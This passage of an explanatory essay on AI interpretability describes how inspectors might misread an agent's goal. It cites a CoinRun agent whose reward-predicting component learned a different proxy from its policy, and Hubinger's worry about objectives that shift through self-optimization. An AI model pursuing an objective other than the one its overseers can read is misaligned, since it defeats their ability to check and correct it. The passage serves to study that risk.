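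Inspectors could also find an objective that isn't the one guiding the agent's actions. In CoinRun, the part of the agent that predicted rewards had learned a different proxy from the part that chose its moves, so someone who read only the predictions would have misjudged where the agent was going. Hubinger was most concerned about systems whose objectives change through their own optimization, as people's seem to. An inspector would have to keep checking such an objective even after reading it correctly.
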